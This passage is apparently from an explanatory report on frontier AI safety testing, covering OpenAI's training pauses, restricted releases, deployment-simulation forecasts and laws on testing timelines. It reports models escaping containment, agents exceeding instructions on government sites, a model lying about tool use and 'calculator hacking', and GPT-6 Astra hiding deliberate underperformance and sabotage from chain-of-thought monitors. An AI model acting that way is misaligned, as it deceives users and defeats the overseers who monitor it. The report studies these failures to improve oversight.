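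OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools.

That summer, OpenAI also let some staff use a model trained to work on long tasks, and they saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company suspended access and built new tests based on what it had learned, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Running the existing tests for another two weeks might not have revealed these failures.

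The second training pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's later incident report tied the pause to a research model that, on 20 September, found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed this to a configuration error. The reason for the pause was easy to misread at first because OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

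OpenAI's suspension lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company paused evaluation of its most capable models as well as training, so testers didn't get extra time with them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the decision had hurt it competitively.

A company can pause training of its next model and still release the ones it has finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna during the week of 21 September, while the pause was in force. Incidents prompted both OpenAI pauses, but not the delay in training that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026.

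### Why these releases gave way

All of OpenAI's decisions followed something alarming, but alarming results did not always lead companies to delay or restrict a release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during hacking tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

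Outside pressure probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to scrap the rollout. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the company, and lawmakers, technical experts, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. But President Donald Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". Political pressure also did not always work. Senator Chris Van Hollen had called on OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, according to a statement shared by lamplighter (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI released it anyway.

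When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks after launching Astra, it had no comfortable lead over Anthropic that would have made waiting easier. In the comparison OpenAI published with Astra's launch, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and two other Anthropic models also beat Astra. Astra led on many of the other tests, so OpenAI wasn't far behind.

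The lack of a promised date seems more important. Astra's release date was unclear, and the October plan for GPT-6.1 seems to have been internal. A manager can move such a date without explaining the change to customers.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the launch of an open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download, that it had publicly scheduled for the following week. Altman said the model needed more safety tests. According to All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release*, OpenAI had already delayed it once that summer, and Altman didn't know how long the extra work would take. He explained that once the weights were out, "they can't be pulled back."

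That delay is unusually relevant because OpenAI moved a public release date to allow more time for testing, without having announced a problem. OpenAI might well keep to its date for a model it can withdraw from its own servers.

### When a restricted release is a waiver

A restricted release lets a company keep some of the benefits of launching while it works on a problem. It amounts to a waiver if the restriction doesn't address the danger that testers found.

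Giving a model only to trusted organisations removes much of the risk that criminals will use it to hack. Mythos is a fairly good example of this. Restricting access protects much less against a model exceeding its instructions, because the model could do so on a trusted customer's systems. It reduces the number of places where this can happen but doesn't make the model behave better.

OpenAI's rules allow the release of a Critical model with adequate safeguards, so GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability did not require a waiver. But OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were adequate. One safeguard was to monitor the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

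OpenAI replied that testers had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra was otherwise less likely to break safety restrictions. It also thought that Astra still struggled to conceal the reasoning needed for complex tasks. These are decent reasons to think the immediate risk was small, but OpenAI released Astra with a known weakness in a safeguard it was relying on, and the limited first stage of the launch did not correct that weakness. By the definition used here, that was a waiver, although OpenAI disclosed it and gave reasons for it.

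Days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

A restricted release serves as an extra period of testing if the company widens access only after the first users' experience supports doing so, but widening access on a schedule is just a launch in two steps. Astra's first stage was due to last only days, which left little time to learn from it, whereas Mythos stayed restricted for months.

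### Delays that nobody announces

The public record can't show how often safety findings delay releases. A company that moves an unannounced launch from March to April has no reason to tell anyone, and may not record safety as the cause. OpenAI's first training pause was probably over when the company described it in August, and the second had been in effect for five days before the public heard about it.

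Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model, which it has never publicly named, after the model played a key role in the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders might never have known about the model without the break-in.

Publicity could also distort the count in the other direction. Companies like to be seen as careful, so they may announce delays for safety and keep quiet about releases that went ahead despite a warning. They could also blame safety for a delay caused mainly by a disappointing product or a shortage of computing power. As with the shuttle waivers, a useful rate would have to include unpublicised cases, such as releases that a company dropped in private.

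## Checking evaluations against company responses and later behaviour

A handful of releases can't show how often companies act on testers' findings, or how often tests correctly predict a model's behaviour in use. In 2026, researchers at Harvard University tried to measure how often companies act by counting their public responses to outside findings. To check predictions, OpenAI forecast how a new model would misbehave and compared the forecasts with real conversations.

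### Public responses to outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines the most worrying of 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected the findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

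The researchers first identified 211 adverse findings. Each came from empirical work, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The last criterion was sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that its own framework covers. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

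A company's response counted only if it was specific and proportionate to the problem. The company had to publicly document a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this standard, 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%) had no response.

The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

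### Responses the count would miss

Companies may have acted on many of the 154 findings without saying so. A developer might have retrained a model and described the result as a general improvement, or kept a new filter secret so attackers wouldn't learn how to get around it. Its own staff might have found the same flaw first. It might also have looked into a finding and reasonably decided it was a false alarm.

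If companies acted on at least half of the 179 findings, they must have responded to at least 65 of the 154, or 42%, without anyone outside noticing. That is possible, but nobody outside the companies can check. Brundage and colleagues complained more broadly that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The 86% is best read as a measure of how often companies don't account publicly for what they did.

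The count could also be too generous to the companies, because its definition of a response requires documentation but not a second test. A developer can announce a safeguard and credit the evaluator for it, even though the safeguard may not work.

The main difficulty in using the 86% to judge the effect of deadlines is that it combines findings made before and after a model's release. Addressing a problem found a week before launch could delay the launch, which is no longer a concern for a problem found six months later. If companies responded equally rarely to both kinds of finding, deadlines would be a poor explanation for the lack of responses. A large share of the findings probably came after release, because academics usually get access to a model at the same time as the public.

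A lower response rate before launch would be some evidence that deadlines matter, but the comparison would be biased because it could miss weaknesses that were fixed before launch. Suppose an evaluator reports a weakness in May, the developer fixes it in June, and the evaluator's report comes out with the model in July. If the report describes only the repaired model, a list of adverse findings would omit the weakness, even though fixing it was one of the best possible outcomes of testing.

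Counts of published safety tests have a similar weakness. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) covers a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results out by launch. The companies could have run other tests privately. They also averaged about 95 releases each, so many of the models were presumably minor versions that nobody would expect to have a full safety report.

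Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They favour formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. If companies had to answer every serious finding, even if only to explain why they would do nothing, researchers could later distinguish the findings a company chose not to act on from those it never answered. They could also compare answers given just before a launch with those given at other times.

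### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes a more basic obstacle to auditing AI companies: they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A forecast that a new model will lie about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies is at least a claim of that kind.

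In June 2026, OpenAI announced a way of making such forecasts, called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off just after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply.

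An automated auditor searches these replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any important ones to their list and write fixed instructions for an AI grader, which counts how often each kind occurs. The share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the two rates.

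The error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 is wrong by a factor of two whether the actual rate is 5 or 20 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People with something to hide may be more common among the excluded users, so the results may not apply to deliberate misuse.

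Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. Some of its mistakes about real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

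This is encouraging, because Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 due to the model's evaluation awareness. But ordinary chats seldom give a model a chance to sabotage its developer, which is partly why evaluators use staged scenarios, even though models easily recognise them.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concerned misaligned behaviour, such as inventing facts. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the model's release.

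After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but they came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to launch. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
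|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because lies about tools more than tripled and the simulation predicted nearly the whole rise. The worst error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

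The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three. OpenAI has good reason to care about that category after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. The 20 categories did not include sycophancy itself.

The researchers had predicted that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's misbehaviour better than assuming it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, but it didn't. Although the simulated forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring method heavily weights large misses on common behaviours, so the bad forecast of how often the model would invent facts cancelled out the good forecast of how often it would lie about tools.

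Williams and colleagues also predicted that simulation would beat estimates based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are drawn from real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. It did so for six of the nine behaviours that both methods covered (p = 0.047). But after seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a programming error in the challenging-prompt estimates and a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts at 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had favoured simulation. The researchers corrected them and say that the win over the challenging prompts no longer confirms their hypothesis.

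Only the original March forecasts existed before release, so they are the most relevant to a launch decision. They did not significantly beat either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

The challenging prompts were a fairly weak baseline for comparison. OpenAI warns in GPT-5.4's system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use, and Williams and colleagues had to fit a line through results from just three earlier models to turn the scores into forecasts. Still, OpenAI uses the prompts when deciding whether to launch a model, so a better forecast of everyday behaviour would be useful.

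Simulation looks stronger for predicting only whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across three releases, its predictions had the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases where a harmful-content rate changed by at least half. Predictions from the challenging prompts were right in seven. Three of their six misses were ties, because neither the old nor the new model gave an extremist answer to any of the prompts.

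But before a launch, nobody knows which rates will change that much. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, which is good enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. This error is the difference between the grader's counts before and after release. If the grader misses a kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate. The graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so a model that learned to hide its intentions there could pass both checks.

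### Common faults and rare ones

Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and reached the public with that model. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 launch and concluded that the audit would have found the problem before release. Calculator hacking was the only new misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Williams and colleagues call this result limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

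To find out why some forecasts were so far off, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were identical to the originals, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

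Rare faults are harder to detect, and OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A service handling 100 million messages a day could produce 500 such failures daily without the simulations detecting them. Replaying more conversations lets the simulations measure rarer behaviour, but the number required grows as Kaur calculated for clean trials.

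The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, from which Williams and colleagues infer that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This assumes that the auditor notices any new behaviour that appears at least ten times among roughly 700,000 replies. The auditor's one known success, with calculator hacking, is weak support for such a strong assumption.

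How often a model shows a behaviour can also change after launch. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. OpenAI changes its models' standing instructions after release, which may explain part of this variation. So a forecast that was right in the first month could be wrong by the third.

### Does automation make up for lost time?

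Deployment simulation should save testers a good deal of work, because a developer builds the system once and can then reuse the old conversations and graders for each new model. OpenAI says that coverage depends more on computing power and less on people writing new tests. The company can also repeat the simulation on the final version instead of relying on an earlier snapshot.

Building a realistic simulation takes longer. More than six weeks passed between the two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4, though the researchers don't say how much of that time they spent on the improvements. A developer can do this work between launches, but may have to repeat it for new products.

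Outside evaluators with one week of access could run a version of this test using public conversations instead of private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and got an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. Tests with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For misaligned behaviour, hiding the model's reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

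Simulation is hardest when a model uses tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. But a coding agent may make hundreds of requests to files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm that testers are trying to predict.

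The researchers had another AI model imitate the tools instead. They gave it the original record of the work, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a separate model one real and one simulated session and asked it which was real. It wrongly picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, compared with 11.6% without the extra material.

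OpenAI used this approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. GPT-5.5 came out as more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, and OpenAI released it in April 2026. The increases may have been small enough to accept, but OpenAI's post doesn't include a rate of misbehaviour that would stop a launch. Without one, a more accurate forecast may not change the decision to launch.

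Automation can also save many hours of reading test results. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has AI reviewers search transcripts for signs that a model cheated. The reviewers still need a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with clear examples of what should and shouldn't count, which CAISI provides along with a general category for anything else. Evaluators may catch a lot of cheating and still not know how capable the model is, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

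None of these methods replaces the slow work of elicitation, expert red teaming or trials with human participants. A model's replies to old chats are weak evidence of whether it could help a skilled biologist make a weapon, particularly if no user in the sample asked for that kind of help. OpenAI presents simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing and targeted work on rare, severe risks.

Some problems also start before there is a finished model to simulate. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff react to an alarming result. Evaluators have to examine these controls inside the company, and faster automated tests won't replace that work.

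How much automation helps depends partly on what companies do with the time it saves. If they use simulation to find common faults, testers can spend the whole testing period on rare and dangerous ones. But if a company uses automation to justify a shorter testing period, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the slow tests may get no more time than before.

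## Laws and company policies that set the timing of tests

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on the safety of advanced AI models, but none requires a fixed number of days of testing. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code that gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period. AI companies once promised to test at set intervals, measured in computing power and months, but now rely more on reviews at certain stages of a model's development. Anthropic's 14-day wait, announced in November 2026, is a rare company promise that specifies a number of days, though it delays research rather than release.

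### Twenty business days in the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act doesn't set a time for testing. The details are in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

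Under Appendix 3.4, developers must give evaluation teams "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests. The appendix suggests, as an illustration, that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". That is four working weeks, longer than most published testing periods for outside evaluators.

The appendix requires developers to allow appropriate time for testing, which depends on the risk, the test method and how new the method is, but it sets no fixed legal minimum. A developer could argue that a familiar test needs only a week, though by the same reasoning a new test for a new danger might need two months. The appendix also doesn't fix the day on which the period starts or require evaluators to spend it on the version that the company will release, so four weeks with an early snapshot might count.

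In that time, evaluators must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant criminals or other misusers could. Where appropriate, the developer must give them the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, as well as earlier test results. It must also provide enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineering support to fix bugs that make the model look weaker than it is.

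A developer that has signed the Code must finish its full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market, and may release it there only if the developer itself judges the risks acceptable under criteria it set in advance. Earlier in development, it can run lighter automated tests at points it chooses.

The developer must also give regulators a report on the model before release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. However, the Code allows a company acting in good faith to send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

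Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators to test the model too, with adequate time and access. A developer can skip this if the new model is at least about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process or was on sale before the Code came out. To qualify, the new model must not outscore the old one on simple benchmarks, except by small margins that don't materially raise the risk. Flagship models would rarely qualify, because companies build them to outscore earlier models.

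A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that followed both examples, one after the other, would have to start about eight weeks before launch. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

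Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to restrict or withdraw a model. But it can impose these penalties only for breaking the Act, and the Code is not law. If a developer gave its evaluators only ten days, the Commission would still have to show that the evaluation fell short of what the Act requires.

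Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access to models but doesn't explain what that means in practice. They suggest that evaluators might need only to send prompts and read the answers for a minor update, but should be able to examine the model's internal workings when its abilities have increased sharply. The Code's guidance on time is more specific than its guidance on access.

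### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing.

AEF-1 also mentions 20 business days. In the passage Chen quotes, it describes at least that long as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". This describes what evaluators tend to need, and it doesn't cover minor updates. One document may also have taken the number from the other, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that four weeks is the right length.

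AEF-1 can't block a release, and no regulator enforces it. It is probably most useful in negotiation. An evaluator offered five days with a new kind of model can cite a published standard when asking for more time, or decline the work.

### Reports due by release day

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying a new frontier model". In that report, the larger companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

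Under SB 53, the safety report is due by release day, but the company decides when testing starts and how long it lasts. It could comply after a day of testing if it described the work truthfully. If the law had applied in July 2025, xAI would probably have broken it by releasing Grok 4 six weeks before the safety report.

The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or "pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they choose. A company on the three-month schedule could use a model internally for most of that period before the state received a summary.

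California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.2% of revenue. A single fine would probably cost such a company less than delaying an important launch by a few weeks.

SB 53 may have more effect on timing by holding large developers to their own published safety frameworks. If a company promised 20 days of testing in its framework, the state could penalise it for stopping after 10. But a company can change its framework, and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could apparently shorten a testing period just before a launch and explain the change afterwards. A company can also avoid the risk of a penalty by never promising a number of days.

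New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state legislature had passed a stricter version that June, which would have banned a large developer from releasing a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The final law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither version set a minimum testing time.

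### Tests triggered by computing power and the calendar

The first company safety policies based testing intervals on effective compute rather than launch dates. Effective compute is the amount of computing used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The aim was to test a model again before it could become much more capable.

| Policy | When the company planned to test again |
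|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | After any increase of more than twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | After every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements |

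Under Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a model could be due for testing in the middle of training, long before anyone had chosen a launch date. If the tests showed that the model was too capable for its safeguards, the company would pause training. A bad result would have had more influence at that stage than it usually has a week before release.

But a testing schedule creates its own deadlines. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It also voluntarily disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. The delay was trivial, but a similar lapse today could break California law if the company's published framework included the interval.

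Computing power has also become a less reliable trigger for testing, because much of a model's ability now comes from post-training and better scaffolds. Anthropic added the six-month rule partly because it had no good way to convert these improvements into effective compute.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, relies on risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. They cover the dangers from its models and what it is doing about them. The new version also dropped the earlier promise to pause training, regardless of what rivals did, if safeguards fell behind. The reports follow a schedule, but they can draw on tests that the company ran at different times, and a launch doesn't have to wait for the next report.

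The Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a fixed 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before using the model widely inside the company. Most of the rules in this section protect the public from a finished model, but this review also protected the company's own systems. A day is long enough to run automated tests and read some transcripts, but too short for several rounds of elicitation, let alone a trial with human participants.

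### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, no longer uses the twofold increase in computing as a trigger. It applies when the company plans to release a frontier model, or when an AI agent used only by its own staff is a big step up in ability. If a model reaches the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, which is why it paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

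The framework sets no minimum number of days for any of this. It also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and then say publicly that it is making the adjustment. The same company leaders who approve launches would make that decision.

In November 2026, OpenAI described one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. This improves on a single decision before release, because a bad result can stop a model before thousands of employees use it.

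OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes an even earlier check. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, these would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for these practices. The post therefore indicates where OpenAI thinks checks should go, but doesn't show that it already had to follow such a rule.

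Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also moved towards reviews. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before public launch if a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. It does the same before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

A review can last a day or a month, depending on how much evidence the reviewers want. If managers have already announced a launch date, they can still shorten the final review, as they can a test. Earlier reviews are harder to shorten because customers aren't waiting for the result, though colleagues may be.

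### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They apply to starting to train a new model, using a finished one for research, and releasing it to the public.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company could extend the delay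 "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Safety staff gain time to build harder tests before the model exists, but they may not gain any time between the end of training and release. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the original schedule.

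For the first 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of ...", Anthropic has committed not to use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment in full. The wait is meant to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models.

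The fourteen-day wait contains ten business days, half the period in the European Code. The commitment doesn't require anyone to test the model during the wait or to act on the results. Anthropic can still use the model for other work, such as safety research, and it decides which models advance the frontier. The wait starts after training, but Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 before its training had finished. The wording doesn't make clear whether staff could use such unfinished versions for capabilities research.

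Still, two weeks is much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. If evaluators did use the time for testing, they might catch a problem before the model helped shape its successor. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time, which suggests they weren't yet part of the company's safety framework. California therefore probably couldn't penalise Anthropic for not following them.

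Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches had already been delayed as a result. The pause ends when the filters are good enough, not on a set date, so hurrying the work would help only if the filters got better. But Anthropic decides when they are good enough, and it can still release models to selected customers during the pause.

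To support these restrictions, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The extra staff could matter more to testing than the six weeks, since an understaffed team may be unable to use more time.

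*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much the steps would slow AI development. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Keeping up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

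These forecasts have a lot of uncertainty, and they predict the pace of AI progress rather than the quality of testing. Six weeks of security work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

### Proposals for federal rules

Amodei also asked Congress to require a version of the wait by law. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Häggström notes that Amodei isn't willing to adopt this longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same.

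The proposed law would also require a risk assessment each time a company started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. Unlike the laws in California and New York, the proposal would let the government block both public releases and internal use if a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the risks are hard to assess.

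Other American proposals focus more on who does the testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require AI companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). OpenAI backs the bill. Evaluators could then start testing well before the final snapshot, but embedding them wouldn't by itself guarantee a minimum time with any particular model.

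In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry polices its own brokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company, and a requirement to fix what testers find.

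## The debate over when testing should happen

Critics of last-minute testing disagree about what should replace it. Some evaluators want more weeks with a model before its public release. METR and others want testing to happen before a company's own staff start using the model. METR has also tried assessing whole companies on a schedule unconnected to launches. The AI Futures Project warns that delaying public release could do harm if nothing else slows down. Launch dates also have some advantages.

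### More weeks before public release

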